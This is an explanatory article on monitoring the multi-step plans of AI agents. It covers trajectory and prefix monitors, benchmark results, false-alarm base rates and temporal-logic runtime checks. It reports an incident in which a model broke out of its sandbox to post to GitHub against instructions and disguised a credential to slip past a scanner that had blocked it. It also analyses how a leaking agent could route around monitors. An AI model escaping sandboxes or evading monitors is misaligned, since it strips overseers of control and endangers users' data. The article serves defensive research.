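# Monitoring the Multi-Step Plans of AI Agents When Their Objectives Are Unknown and Their Plans Cannot Be Listed

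## What it means to monitor a plan, and why it is hard

An AI agent is a computer program, today usually a large language model with access to software tools, that carries out a task by running a command, reading the result and choosing the next command, for minutes or days. Monitoring an agent means watching what it does, and sometimes what goes on inside it, to notice trouble early enough to intervene. Many safety controls apply to single actions, such as a filter that blocks a forbidden command or a rule that a person must approve each payment. Monitoring a plan is harder because a series of actions may lead to trouble even when no single action is a problem. The monitor has to judge from the actions so far how the rest of the plan is likely to go.

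Computer scientists were trying to infer people's plans from their actions in the 1970s, long before language models. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018) surveys the methods that followed, with uses ranging from dialogue systems to robot soccer. Today's agents are trained networks that can write and run almost any text, and nobody wrote down their objectives.

### A slow database

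Suppose a company asks an agent to repair a customer database that has become slow. The agent can read the tables, rebuild indexes, write to logs, build software packages and reach the outside network. The harm to prevent is that customer records leave the company. There are three ways for that to happen:

| Route | Steps | Cost to the agent | What remains of a leak worth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Export the customer table, then upload the file | 3 | 7 |
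| 2 | Copy the records to a log, then upload the log | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | Build the records into a software package, then publish the package | 6 | 4 |

The numbers are invented. The costs represent effort and delay, not the risk of being caught. A leak is worth 10 to an agent that wants one and nothing to an agent that does not, and the company loses 10 if it happens. Without monitoring, an agent that wants the leak does best by taking route 1. If the company closes route 1, route 2 is nearly as good.

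The first step of each route also has an innocent use. A careful engineer exports a table as a backup before changing it. Logs of slow queries often contain bits of customer data in normal use, and a package is an ordinary way to ship a fix to other servers.

### Actions, trajectories and prefixes

An action is one thing the agent does to its surroundings, normally a call to a tool. *Soteria* (2026), which combines formally verified planning with enforcement while the agent runs, records the tool, its arguments and the result of each call. The arguments matter because the same upload tool can send a performance chart to the company's own server or the customer table to a stranger's.

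The trajectory is the full record of the agent's actions and of what it observed, in order. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026) writes the record after t steps as

τₜ = ((a₁, o₁), …, (aₜ, oₜ)),

where aᵢ is the action at step i and oᵢ is what the environment returned. As long as the agent is still working, this record is a prefix, the part of the trajectory that has happened so far.

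A monitor meant to prevent harm has to judge a trajectory from its prefix, the steps taken so far. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of whether language models can foresee misconduct, marks the step at which the first openly unethical action occurs. In after-the-fact detection, the judge sees the whole trajectory, but in what the benchmark calls predictive monitoring, it sees only the steps before the marked one and has to forecast the outcome. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) describes a detector that scores each prefix as it comes in, because a label on the finished trajectory would come too late to stop an action such as sending an email.

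In the database example, the open step is the upload. Once it has happened, there is little doubt about what the agent was doing, but the data has already left the company. Just after the export, the data is still inside the company, but a backup is still a good explanation. A monitor has to work somewhere between these two points, with stronger evidence than the export provides but before the upload happens.

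The overseer is the person or organisation responsible for the agent, here the company, and can inspect the agent's work, block an action or stop the agent. The monitor is the system that reads evidence about the agent and raises an alarm for the overseer. It might be a set of rules, a second language model or a small classifier. An alarm on a harmless trajectory is a false alarm. It interrupts a repair that the company wanted, and people who get too many false alarms stop reading alarms.

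### Plans, policies and patterns

A plan is a sequence of actions, or a rule for choosing them, that leads to a goal. That is not the same thing as a policy. In the notation above, the agent draws its next action from a policy π,

aₜ₊₁ ~ π(· | x, τₜ),

which is a probability distribution over actions, given the task x and the record so far. Every agent has a policy, even one that acts at random. A perfect copy of the policy would let the overseer predict the agent's next move in any situation without necessarily revealing what the move was for. Albrecht and Stone separate two lines of research on this basis. Policy reconstruction predicts actions. Plan recognition predicts the goal and the route to it, and is often vaguer about the very next action, since a plan may leave the order of its steps open.

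Some plans exist inside the agent before it carries them out. *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or "Intending" to Improve Cognitive Systems* (2022) traces the idea to the philosopher Michael Bratman, who in 1984 distinguished the intention behind a present action from a commitment to a later one. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) turned a similar idea into a test for language models. The model counts as planning if an internal feature already points to a later word, and if suppressing that feature removes the later word from the output and changes both the next word and at least one word in between.

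The simplest case Nainani and colleagues study is a couplet in which the model has to write the second line after "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Earlier work by Lindsey and colleagues had found that in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from Anthropic, the words "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the second line began, and that suppressing "rabbit" produced a different line ending in "habit". Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, also finished the couplet with "habit", but Nainani and colleagues found that its features for that word had an effect only at the very end. They call this improvisation. Both models produced a good rhyme, but only Claude 3.5 Haiku had planned it. Planning a rhyme a few words ahead is very different from planning a leak thirty steps ahead, and Nainani and colleagues do not claim that their criteria are complete.

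We also cannot tell from a system's design alone whether it plans. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) concerns an agent that learned from reward and was not built as a planner. Researchers could still decode complete plans for solving game levels from its internal state.

An observer can also see a plan where the agent had none. Suppose the database agent exports the customer table to test a new index on a copy. Ten steps later the disk is full, so the agent moves the file to a public storage service. Anyone who reads the log backwards will see route 1, although the agent had no representation of the upload when it exported the table. The records have still left the company, so a useful definition of a plan cannot require the agent to represent it. *Conceptual Logical Foundations of Artificial Social Intelligence* (2025) takes a similar view, that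 an agent need not fully represent the plan it is executing and will usually fill in the details as it goes.

How early a given method can work depends on whether the agent planned the leak or improvised it. A detector that reads the model's internal state may be able to detect a planned leak before the export, but if the leak was improvised, there is nothing to detect until shortly before the upload. A rule about exports and uploads applies equally in both cases.

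### Detecting, blocking and deterring

Detecting a harmful plan means recognising it, whether early or late. Blocking it means making one of its steps impossible, which does not require recognising the plan. A company that removes the upload tool closes routes 1 and 2 without learning whether its agent would have used them, though route 3 stays open and honest uploads stop too. Deterring a harmful plan means making it unattractive to the agent, for instance by making inspection likely enough that the leak is no longer worth the risk. This can only work on an agent whose choices respond to the prospect of being caught. A threat of inspection would not have affected the agent with the full disk, because it was not weighing that prospect.

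Working systems mix these. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that combines detection with a temporary block. It reads the whole trajectory and can pause the session and alert the user, who may then let the work continue. *MENTOR* (2026) describes a checker that sits between the agent and its tools. It blocks a call that breaks the rules and returns advice, such as a prerequisite step or corrected arguments. The advice helps an honest agent finish its job, but presumably it would also help a dishonest agent learn which calls the checker allows.

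### Why nobody can list the plans

An agent's plan space, the set of all plans open to it, is too large to list, so a monitor cannot work by marking every harmful plan in advance and comparing those plans with what the agent does. If the agent has 20 possible actions at each step and takes 30 steps, there are 20³⁰ possible sequences, or about 10³⁹. A computer that checked a billion of them every second would need more than two trillion times the age of the universe to finish.

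Plans can also run past thirty steps, and each extra step multiplies the count by 20. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) explains that an agent repeats its cycle of reasoning, tool calls and observation until it completes the task or reaches a limit that somebody has set, such as a maximum number of turns, a timeout or a budget.

The count also treats "upload" as a single action, but tools take arguments, and many arguments are free text. A text of just 100 characters, drawn from the 95 printable characters on an English keyboard, can take about 10¹⁹⁸ values, far more than the number of tool sequences. If the text can be any length, the number of possible values is infinite. *MENTOR* therefore treats the domains of arguments as possibly unbounded.

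Plans that react to events are even harder to list. Suppose each action can either succeed or fail, and the plan is a rule that specifies the next action for every possible sequence of successes and failures. Over 30 steps, such a rule has to cover about a billion situations. With 20 actions to choose from in each, the number of possible rules has about 1.4 billion digits.

These figures overstate the difficulty in one respect. Most of the 10³⁹ sequences achieve nothing, and an overseer doesn't need to look at them one at a time. In route 1, for example, if export and upload are two of the 20 actions, about 6 × 10³⁷ of the sequences contain exactly one export and exactly one upload, with the upload coming later. That is too many to list, but the phrase "an upload after an export" covers them all.

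The phrase does not set the boundary correctly. It wrongly includes the agent that makes a backup and later uploads a performance chart, and it misses routes 2 and 3, along with any fourth route that nobody at the company has thought of. This problem is familiar in plan recognition, where many methods rely on a plan library, a prepared description of the plans an agent might follow. Albrecht and Stone note that such libraries are tedious to write and may be incomplete. Even with a library, the number of plans that could explain the observed actions often grows exponentially.

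### Why the agent's payoffs are uncertain

The size of the plan space would matter less if the overseer knew the agent's objective, because the overseer could then work out which plans serve it and watch for those. In game theory, an agent's objective is expressed by its payoffs, which are how much each outcome is worth to it. A programmer writes a traditional chess program's payoffs into the code, where anyone can read them. A trained network consists of a very large number of numerical weights, and its objective isn't written out anywhere in them. The agent's instructions show only what the user wants, which may differ from the agent's objective.

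Actions are also a poor guide to an agent's objective, because the same action can serve different ones. An agent trying only to speed up a database may export the customer table, and so may an agent trying to leak it. If both are equally likely to do so, the export doesn't help the overseer distinguish between them. The objective may also change during the task. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) points out that outsiders can hide instructions in the emails and web pages an agent reads, leading it to make a series of tool calls that look ordinary but together do harm.

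The usual way to reason under this kind of uncertainty is to define a set of types, each of which is a hypothesis about the agent's objective, abilities and costs. For the database agent, one type wants only a fast database, a second values a leak at 10, and a third values it at 5. The third type would never use route 3, which costs 6, so a company facing it could guard only the first two routes. Against the second type, the same precautions leave route 3 open, and the agent would still gain 4 by using it. Misjudging how much the agent wants something can therefore do as much harm as misjudging what it wants.

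Albrecht and Stone warn that if the list of types is wrong, the predictions can be wrong too, and the overseer will not be able to detect the error from the probabilities assigned to the types. Those probabilities only compare the listed types with one another. An overseer who considers only the honest repairer and the deliberate leaker will assign the agent with the full disk to one of them, perhaps with great confidence, even if it is neither.

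Most plan recognition methods also assume that the observed agent does not know about the observer. That may be a fair assumption for a shopper or a video-game player. But an agent that wants the leak and knows about the monitor has a reason to choose, from a huge number of possible plans, one whose early steps look like honest repair work.

### Three families of methods

Researchers who use game theory ask which measures would serve the overseer best, given the objectives the agent might have and how it would respond. Planning researchers ask which sequences of actions lead to harm, which rules over sequences would exclude them, and which goal best explains the actions observed so far. Others examine the model's written reasoning and internal activations to see whether they reveal a plan before the agent's actions do.

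## Harm that lies in the sequence and not in any single step

In July 2026 OpenAI described how a new model had behaved during limited internal use. The model could work alone for very long periods and had recently disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry. It often looked for a way around a restriction, whereas earlier models usually gave up when they ran into one.

One of the model's tasks was to speed up the training of a small language model, as part of a public contest, and to post the results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The contest's instructions tell entrants to submit on the public website GitHub, and the model followed those instead. To reach GitHub, it spent an hour finding a weakness that let it out of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep it off the outside network. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen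 the method and built it into their own entries.

In another task, the model noticed that other systems had submitted successful solutions that were private, and it tried to get them from the server behind the evaluation. A scanner detected an access credential in the attempt and blocked it. The model then disguised the credential to get it past the scanner, and openly stated this purpose both to the user and in its reasoning.

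Breaking out of a sandbox is a violation on its own, so a good enough check on single actions could in principle have stopped the GitHub submission. The disguised credential is harder to catch this way, because each action on its own looked like the model handling harmless text. Those actions were alarming because the scanner had just blocked the same credential, which is visible only in the trajectory. The block had also shown the model what the scanner detects.

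OpenAI paused access to the model and built the trajectory monitor mentioned in the previous section, which looks for signs that the model is getting around a user's instruction or a safety boundary. OpenAI had also found that its models remembered instructions less well on long tasks, so it trained the model to remember them better.

To test the new safeguards, the company replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and the company judged all the missed ones low severity. One missed action was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill. The command timed out before it ran, so its low severity was partly due to luck.

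OpenAI gives no counts, so outsiders cannot calculate what share of the misbehaviour the safeguards caught. It also notes that a replayed run may not repeat the original misbehaviour, so a run without an alert may have contained nothing for the monitor to catch. Because every task in the test came from a past failure, the test could not show how often the monitor interrupts legitimate work. OpenAI says only that the first version was deliberately conservative and that it has been tuning the system to interrupt less.

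### Judging a step, a trajectory or a prefix

A monitor may have to judge a finished trajectory, forecast from a prefix, or decide whether a single proposed action is acceptable. It may do one of these tasks well and another badly.

In the database example, a check on the upload would block it if the customer table were visible in the request. But if the agent first compresses the exported file and gives it an ordinary name, the upload looks like any other archive, and the check cannot detect the customer table without information about the earlier steps.

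Most recent "step-level" monitors receive the earlier steps along with the proposed action, so the name is a little misleading. *PROACT-Agent* (2026) treats the whole prefix as the thing to judge, on the grounds that a later prefix can be unsafe even if all the earlier ones were safe.

A label on a whole trajectory may still depend on one step. *HazardAuditor* (2026) counts a record as unsafe if and only if at least one tool call, or one thing the agent produced, was unauthorised. That rule works for a leak that ends in a forbidden upload, but it works less well for a series of calls that are all authorised and do harm only in combination.

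*StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the same monitors on finished trajectories and on proposed actions. AgentDoG, a model trained to diagnose finished trajectories, averaged 74.1% accuracy on trajectories and 52.5% on actions. TS-Guard, trained on single tool calls, did better on actions (84.0%) than on trajectories (71.5%). The paper's own monitor, also called StepGuard, reached 83.0% on trajectories and 84.8% on actions. GPT-5.4, a general OpenAI model with no special training as a guard, reached 83.0% on trajectories and 81.3% on actions.

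StepGuard was trained on sets of synthetic trajectories that share a beginning and then split. In one branch the agent takes the risky action, in another it refuses, and in a third it finds a safe way to continue. A further trajectory uses the same tools for harmless work, so that the monitor does not learn to treat the tools themselves as unsafe. This is a sensible way to teach a monitor which action matters, but the procedure discards any plan without a single identifiable unsafe action. The training data therefore leaves out the purest form of the problem, where harm arises only from the combination of steps.

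### Forecasting from steps that look innocent

*PreAct-Bench*, published in June 2026, comes closer to that form. It contains 1,000 paired trajectories from academia, law, cybersecurity, politics and daily life. In each pair, one trajectory completes a task honestly and the other completes it with a hidden unethical aim. The monitor sees only the steps before the first openly unethical one. In one example, an agent working on university admissions publishes the criteria, revises the scoring weights and discusses how well applicants fit particular staff members. Each step is ordinary, but together they prepare for admitting applicants someone has already chosen.

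The benchmark scores monitors by F1, which combines two rates. Precision is the share of alarms that are right, and recall is the share of harmful trajectories that set off an alarm. If P is precision and R is recall,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

A perfect monitor has an F1 of 1. If half the trajectories in a test are harmful, a monitor that raises an alarm every time has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5, or 0.667. Any F1 score on a balanced test should be compared with 0.667, not 0.

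| Monitor | F1 with every step before the open wrong | F1 with the first 40% of those steps |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.907 | – |
| GPT-5-mini, which also wrote the trajectories | 0.852 | 0.816 |
| Gemma3-27B, an open model from Google | 0.839 | 0.258 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.815 | – |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba | 0.796 | 0.266 |
| Probe on the activations of Llama 3.3 70B | 0.774 | 0.044 |
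| An alarm every time | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Qwen3Guard, three sizes of a safety filter | 0.175 to 0.261 | 0.040 to 0.150 |

These are averages over the five domains. Two small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Gemma3-4B, scored 0.667 with the full prefix, which suggests that they flagged nearly everything. The Qwen3Guard filters did far worse because they rarely flagged steps that look ethical on their own.

Most of the warning comes shortly before the openly harmful step. Gemma3-27B was useful at that point but nearly useless with only 40% of the steps, and the probe's performance fell even further. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, averaged 0.789 with 40% of the steps but 0.613 with all of them. More evidence should not make a forecaster worse, so this puzzling result is a reason to treat small differences between the scores with some suspicion.

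Switching on step-by-step reasoning also made the Qwen3 models worse. The largest model's score fell from 0.796 to 0.588 and the 8B model's from 0.727 to 0.627, though the 4B model's hardly changed. GPT-5-mini sorted the reasoning behind the missed cases and found two main faults. The models treated anything that followed a formal procedure as safe, or they checked each step separately instead of forecasting where the steps together would lead. The comparison covers only one family of fairly small models, so it doesn't show that reasoning would hurt a current frontier model.

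The human score also warrants some caution. People rated a sample of 40 trajectories per domain, and the researchers removed raters whose F1 was below 0.3, which raises the average. The remaining raters agreed only moderately. On complete trajectories, where the harm was fully visible, people scored between 0.76 and 0.86 depending on the domain. If those figures are on the same scale as the human score, people did better when they saw less of a trajectory, which is hard to believe.

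The trajectories are also artificial. GPT-5-mini wrote them, and the researchers then removed giveaway phrases such as "presented as". Each has 5 to 10 steps, and every harmful one involves a hidden aim. The benchmark therefore excludes cases like the database agent with the full disk, so a monitor could score well on it and still miss harm that nobody planned.

### Whether forecasts make agents safer

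Other tests confirm that the forecast improves as the harm gets closer. *JANUS* (2026) measured how often attacks on an agent succeeded when its monitor, VANGUARD, received different amounts of the trajectory. The success rate was 28.0% with the first quarter, 17.5% with half, and 7.2% with the whole trajectory. Unlike the scores above, the last figure does not strictly measure forecasting, because the whole trajectory includes the unsafe action.

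Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, asked seven models to predict, several actions ahead, which actions in recorded trajectories would break a safety rule. As the forecasts reached further ahead, several models caught a much smaller share of the risky actions, while their overall accuracy stayed fairly steady. This can happen because most actions are harmless. If 95 actions in 100 are safe, a model that always predicts "safe" is 95% accurate but catches none of the risky actions.

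Working agents then received the forecasts, either as optional advice or as a check that could block an action. Without forecasts, an agent built on Qwen3.5-27B scored 76.8 out of 100 for following safety rules on a set of office-type computer tasks. It scored 73.4 with advice and 85.1 with blocking. Blocking used about six times as much text processing per task, averaged over the models.

Blocking seemed to help, but Zhao and colleagues also tried reversing the content of the forecasts. The safety score rose to 90.1, higher than with the real forecasts, while task completion fell from 82.4 to 13.7. An agent that gets little done has few chances to break rules. Replacing the forecast with irrelevant text also raised the safety score, with a smaller drop in task completion. A fall in violations is weak evidence that a monitor predicted anything correctly, unless someone also checks how many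 legitimate tasks the agent completed.

In a further test, each proposed action was first run in an isolated copy of the environment so that the monitor could see its actual effect. Violations still occurred later in the trajectory. A monitor can know an action's immediate effect without knowing what the action makes possible ten steps later.

### When to intervene

A monitor can correctly identify a trajectory as risky and still interrupt it at the wrong moment. *PASTABench* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, September 2026) marks two turns in each of its 1,139 trajectories. The earliest-signal turn is the first at which an observer could see a sign of the risk, and the trigger turn is when harm becomes unavoidable. In one trajectory, the early signal is a tag that marks some files as critical, and the trigger is the agent's command to skip the confirmation and delete them all. A well-timed interruption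 comes at or after the signal and before the trigger.

GPT-4o, the best of the 16 models tested, interrupted at the right time and named the right kind of risk in 40.74% of trajectories. On average, the models interrupted too early in 46.6% of trajectories and too late in 0.44%. The figure for late interruptions may be too low, because the definitions do not make clear whether a monitor that never interrupts counts as late.

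Sun and colleagues traced many early interruptions to particular words. In a flight-booking task, the small model Llama-3.1-8B stopped the agent at an ordinary payment page in the second round, but the real problem, a mismatch in the passenger's name, didn't appear until the sixth. When the researchers replaced words such as "transfer" and "knife" with neutral ones, Gemini 2.5 Pro moved from an early to a well-timed interruption in 115 trajectories. The open models in that comparison did so in 25 to 27.

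Every trajectory in the benchmark contains both a signal and a trigger. The early interruptions show that monitors react before there is anything to react to, but without harmless trajectories the benchmark can't measure the false-alarm rate for ordinary work, and a monitor that stopped every agent at the first turn would never be late. The test also withholds the user's original request from the monitor, although a company guarding its own database would normally have that request. GPT-4o, which performed best, also produced the initial labels marking the signals and triggers, although people later checked them.

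Many of the tested models are old. GPT-4o and the Llama 3.1 models date from 2024, and the newest, Gemini 3 Pro, is from late 2025. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) give more recent results in *StepSafe* and do include harmless trajectories. They collected 4,033 trajectories from five benchmarks and marked the last step at which an intervention could still prevent the harm. They counted how many harmful trajectories each monitor let past that step and how many harmless ones it interrupted at any point.

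| Monitor | Harmful trajectories not stopped in time | Harmless trajectories interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.0% | 17.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22.2% | 11.5% |
| StepSafe, larger version | 21.7% | 25.2% |
| StepSafe, smaller version | 27.6% | 20.0% |
| StepGuard | 32.7% | 21.5% |
| AgentDoG | 8.2% | 58.7% |
| ShieldAgent | 4.7% | 65.3% |

AgentDoG and ShieldAgent, both built to judge whole trajectories, have excellent results in the first column, but they achieve them by interrupting most of the harmless work. Among the others, the newest general models do best, though even Claude Sonnet 5 interrupts about one harmless trajectory in nine.

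StepSafe is trained to choose between continuing, asking and stopping. It is rewarded for continuing until the first sign of risk, for asking a question while an answer could still settle the matter, and for stopping at the last step at which the harm can still be prevented. In route 1 of the database example, this would mean letting the export through, perhaps asking what the file is for, and stopping the upload. According to Gu and colleagues, StepSafe stops 59.1% of harmful trajectories at the last preventable step or one action earlier. A language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, marked these steps, so the timing results are only as reliable as its judgement of when the harm became unavoidable.

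Checking at every step also gives a monitor more chances to raise a false alarm. If the chance is 1% at each step, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false alarm over 30 steps is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. Keeping the chance for the whole trajectory at 1% would require a rate of about 0.03% per step.

*Learn then Bet* (2026) deals with this by letting evidence build up across steps. It feeds yes-or-no warning signs, such as a repeated action, into a betting rule and intervenes when the rule says to stop. In the standard form of such a rule, an imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit and bets against the idea that the run is harmless. After each step the gambler's wealth W changes to

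Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ × (1 + λ(xₜ − p₀)),

where xₜ is 1 if the warning sign appears and 0 if it does not, p₀ is how often the sign appears in harmless runs, and λ is the size of the bet. If p₀ is 5% and λ is 5, a warning sign multiplies the wealth by 5.75 and its absence multiplies it by 0.75. On a harmless run these balance out, and the average wealth stays at 1. A theorem known as Ville's inequality then says that the chance of the wealth ever reaching 100 is at most 1%, however long the run. Three warning signs in a row would get it there.

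The limit holds only if p₀ is right for the work the agent is doing. A company that measured p₀ on short repairs and then moved its agents to week-long migrations would have to measure it again.

### Why most alarms can be false

A false-alarm rate of 1% per trajectory sounds strict. Whether it is strict enough depends on how rare harm is. Let π be the share of trajectories that are harmful, d the share of those that the monitor detects, and f the share of harmless ones on which it raises an alarm. The chance that an alarm is right is then

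πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

Suppose that 1 trajectory in 10,000 is harmful, and that the monitor detects 90% of harmful trajectories and raises an alarm on 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million trajectories, 100 are harmful and the monitor catches 90 of them. It also raises 9,999 false alarms, so only 90 of the 10,089 alarms, or 0.9%, are correct. If a person needs five minutes to check each alarm, finding the 90 harmful trajectories takes about 840 hours, and the monitor still misses the other 10.

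The rate of 1 in 10,000 is an assumption, and the share of alarms that are right depends heavily on it. *PreAct-Bench* uses a rate of 8%, taken from studies of how often people send chatbots malicious requests, but acknowledges that this is only a stand-in for how often models misbehave. At that rate, 89% of the same monitor's alarms would be right.

Even at 8%, the benchmark's ranking changes. Gemma3-27B had a better F1 than GPT-5.4, but about two thirds of its alarms would be false. GPT-5.4 missed 31% of the harmful trajectories but raised no false alarms. However, a test of this size can't rule out a low false-alarm rate, which matters when harmful trajectories are rare. A monitor that raises no false alarms on 1,000 harmless trajectories could still have a true false-alarm rate as high as 0.3%. If 1 trajectory in 10,000 is harmful, only about 2% of the alarms from a monitor with that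 rate and GPT-5.4's detection would be correct.

The rates Gu and colleagues measured give a worse result. If 1 trajectory in 10,000 is harmful, only about 1 in 1,500 of Claude Sonnet 5's alarms would be correct. This estimate is probably too pessimistic for everyday use, because the harmless trajectories in a safety benchmark tend to look more suspicious than ordinary work.

One remedy is for the company to add a second monitor and act only when both raise an alarm. Suppose the second monitor has the same rates as the first and their mistakes are independent. It then flags 81 of the 90 harmful trajectories that the first monitor caught and repeats about 100 of the first monitor's 9,999 false alarms. Now 81 of about 181 alarms are correct, or about 45%. However, the two monitors together miss 19 of every 100 harmful trajectories, while one alone missed 10.

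Nearly all of this improvement comes from assuming that the two monitors' errors are independent. If the second monitor repeats half of the first one's false alarms, 5,000 remain and only 1.6% of alarms are correct. Similar overlap is likely, because a legitimate repair that exports the customer table and then uploads a large file would look suspicious to any monitor reading the record. The tests above also suggest that models share errors, since several models in PASTABench reacted to the same words and the reasoning faults in PreAct-Bench recurred across models.

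Monitors can also share mistakes if they were trained on the output of the same model. GPT-5.4 wrote the explanations used to train both StepGuard and Tri-Guard, the monitor that Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*. A company that used one to check the other would be relying partly on GPT-5.4 both times. Two monitors that have never disagreed on a harmless trajectory provide little more than one would. A second check is more useful if it draws on different evidence, such as a record of where the data went, a question to the person who ordered the repair, or a probe on the model's activations.

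### What an alarm is good for

An alarm that is right 0.9% of the time is a poor reason to halt a repair, but it may be a good reason to ask the user a question. In the database example, a leak does the company 10 units of harm. Suppose that halting an honest repair does 1 unit, and that a short pause to ask the user about the export does 0.05 and would expose a leak if there was one. Halting is then worthwhile when the chance of a leak is above 10%, and asking is worthwhile above 0.5%. A single alarm, at 0.9%, justifies asking. Two independent alarms raise the chance to 45%, which justifies halting, but two alarms that share half their mistakes raise it only to 1.6%, which still justifies only asking.

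*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends graded responses, from slowing or pausing the agent to isolating it or shutting it off, with thresholds that depend on how serious the problem is. It also recommends controls outside the agent's reasoning, where the agent cannot tamper with them.

Tri-Guard has a different middle option between allowing an action and refusing it, which is to send the plan back with an explanation of what is wrong. This is meant to preserve the legitimate part of a task when an outsider has inserted harmful instructions. Existing monitors recognised only 58.57% of such attacks on average, and the agent then completed the original task in fewer than 2.31% of the recognised cases. With Tri-Guard, the average share of attacks that succeeded fell from 74.45% to 10.42%, and the share of tasks completed rose from 28.45% to 68.60%.

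For the database agent, sending the plan back could mean telling it to make its backup on the company's own server and leave the customer table out of anything it uploads. This would delay an honest agent by about a minute. According to the Singapore document, whoever controls the system should also be ready to undo an agent's effects. That would work for a deleted index, which the company can rebuild, but not for customer records that somebody else has already copied.

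## Rules that cover many plans without listing them

A company can forbid a whole class of plans with one rule about the order of events, such as "once the agent has read customer records, nothing leaves the network without approval". A monitor can apply this rule without working out which plan the agent is following. It only has to record whether the agent has read any records and whether somebody has approved a transfer. Checking a running system step by step against a written specification is called runtime verification, and computer scientists studied its limits well before language-model agents existed.

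### What a monitor can enforce by watching and halting

A rule over trajectories is a safety property if every violation shows in some finite prefix. Write σ for a trajectory and σ[..i] for its first i steps. The rule is a safety property if, for every σ that breaks it,

there is a step i such that σ[..i] followed by any continuation also breaks it.

"No unapproved transfer after a read" meets this definition because nothing the agent does after such a transfer can undo the violation. "The agent eventually deletes every file it exports" does not meet it. No matter how long the agent has waited, it may still delete an exported file at the next step, so no prefix proves a violation.

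Schneider (2000) proved in *Enforceable Security Policies* that a monitor that observes only the steps a program takes, and can respond only by halting it, can enforce nothing but safety properties. Such a monitor cannot look ahead, so it has to evaluate each prefix of a run as if the run might end there.

A monitor cannot enforce every safety property by halting the agent. Suppose customers must never be locked out of the database for more than 60 seconds. If the agent has already locked them out for 59 seconds, halting it leaves the lock in place, and the lockout still exceeds the limit. Schneider also assumes that the monitor needs only finite memory, that it can stop the program, and that the program can neither tamper with the monitor nor act unseen. The last assumption is hard to meet for agents that write software, as OpenAI's sandbox escape showed.

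Some policies concern how different possible runs compare, but a monitor observes only the run that took place. For example, whether a performance chart leaks customer data depends on how the chart would have looked if the table had held different records. The monitor can enforce a stricter rule, such as "no charts leave the company", but this also stops harmless charts.

In *Edit Automata*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003) later studied monitors that can also suppress an action without ending the run, or insert an action of their own. These monitors can enforce some rules that are not safety properties. For the deletion rule, the monitor could delete any leftover files itself when the agent finishes. For the transfer rule, it could hold an upload until somebody approves it and let the agent carry on meanwhile, if the agent's next step does not need the result of the upload.

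### An automaton for the database agent

An automaton is a machine with a set of states and a table that gives the next state for each event. The transfer rule needs three states:

| Current state | Agent reads customer records | Agent attempts an outbound transfer | A person approves a transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean (the start) | Go to "records read" | Allow | No change |
| Records read | No change | Refuse | Go to "approved" |
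| Approved | Go to "records read" | Allow, then go to "records read" | No change |

Every other action goes through and leaves the state unchanged. An approval covers one transfer and lapses if the agent reads more records before using it.

In route 1, the export moves the automaton to "records read", and it then blocks the upload. It also blocks route 2, because copying records to a log requires reading them. An honest agent can still make its backup, but it has to ask before uploading a chart. The agent with the full disk also has to ask, and the monitor does not need to determine what that agent intended.

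The table covers a very large number of plans. Suppose one of the agent's 20 possible actions reads records, one transfers data out, and nobody gives approval. Of the roughly 10³⁹ sequences of 30 actions, the automaton rejects about 45%, or 5 × 10³⁸. It uses one table lookup per step and works equally well on longer runs.

Route 3 ends with the agent publishing a software package. If the company did not class "publish" as a transfer, the automaton treats it as one of the other actions and allows it. An agent that wants the leak loses its two easiest routes but still gains 4 from Route 3. Schneider warned about this mistake. A system may offer many ways to send a message, some of them hard to find, and the rule works only if its definition of sending includes them all.

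Such mistakes are easy to make. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* sorted tools into risk classes by keywords in their names and compared the result with hand labels for 54 tools. The keywords found 84% of the correct labels. An earlier version used "ack" to detect acknowledgements, but this matched the "ack" in "Slack", so the monitor counted Slack tools as approvals.

Reclassifying "publish" closes route 3 but leaves open a fourth route that nobody has thought of. A sturdier solution is to put the check on the network connection, so that anything leaving the company counts as a transfer, whatever tool sent it. Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, proves that blocking prevents every forbidden effect under four conditions: every effect passes through a checkpoint, the checks and effects happen one at a time, the checkpoint rejects every forbidden action,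 and rejected actions do not run. Without the second condition, an agent could start two uploads at once, and one approval would let both through if the monitor checked both before recording that the approval had been used.

Ferrando also shows that no monitor can be exact if it cannot distinguish two prefixes that need different verdicts. For example, a monitor that receives only the words "build package" cannot tell a package full of customer records from a clean one. It must refuse both or allow both, whatever rule it uses, unless it also receives information about what went into the package.

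### Temporal rules in use

Researchers usually write rules of this kind in temporal logic, which adds words such as "always" and "previously" to ordinary logic. According to *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, it has become the dominant language for specifying what agents may do. A first attempt at the database rule would be

G ((transfer ∧ O read) → O approve),

where G means "at every step" and O means "at some earlier step". This is weaker than the automaton, because a single approval covers every later transfer. The approval should also concern the same file and recipient as the transfer. *MENTOR* attaches its rules to particular entities, such as one customer's order, but the person writing a rule still has to state how a tool call matches the entity.

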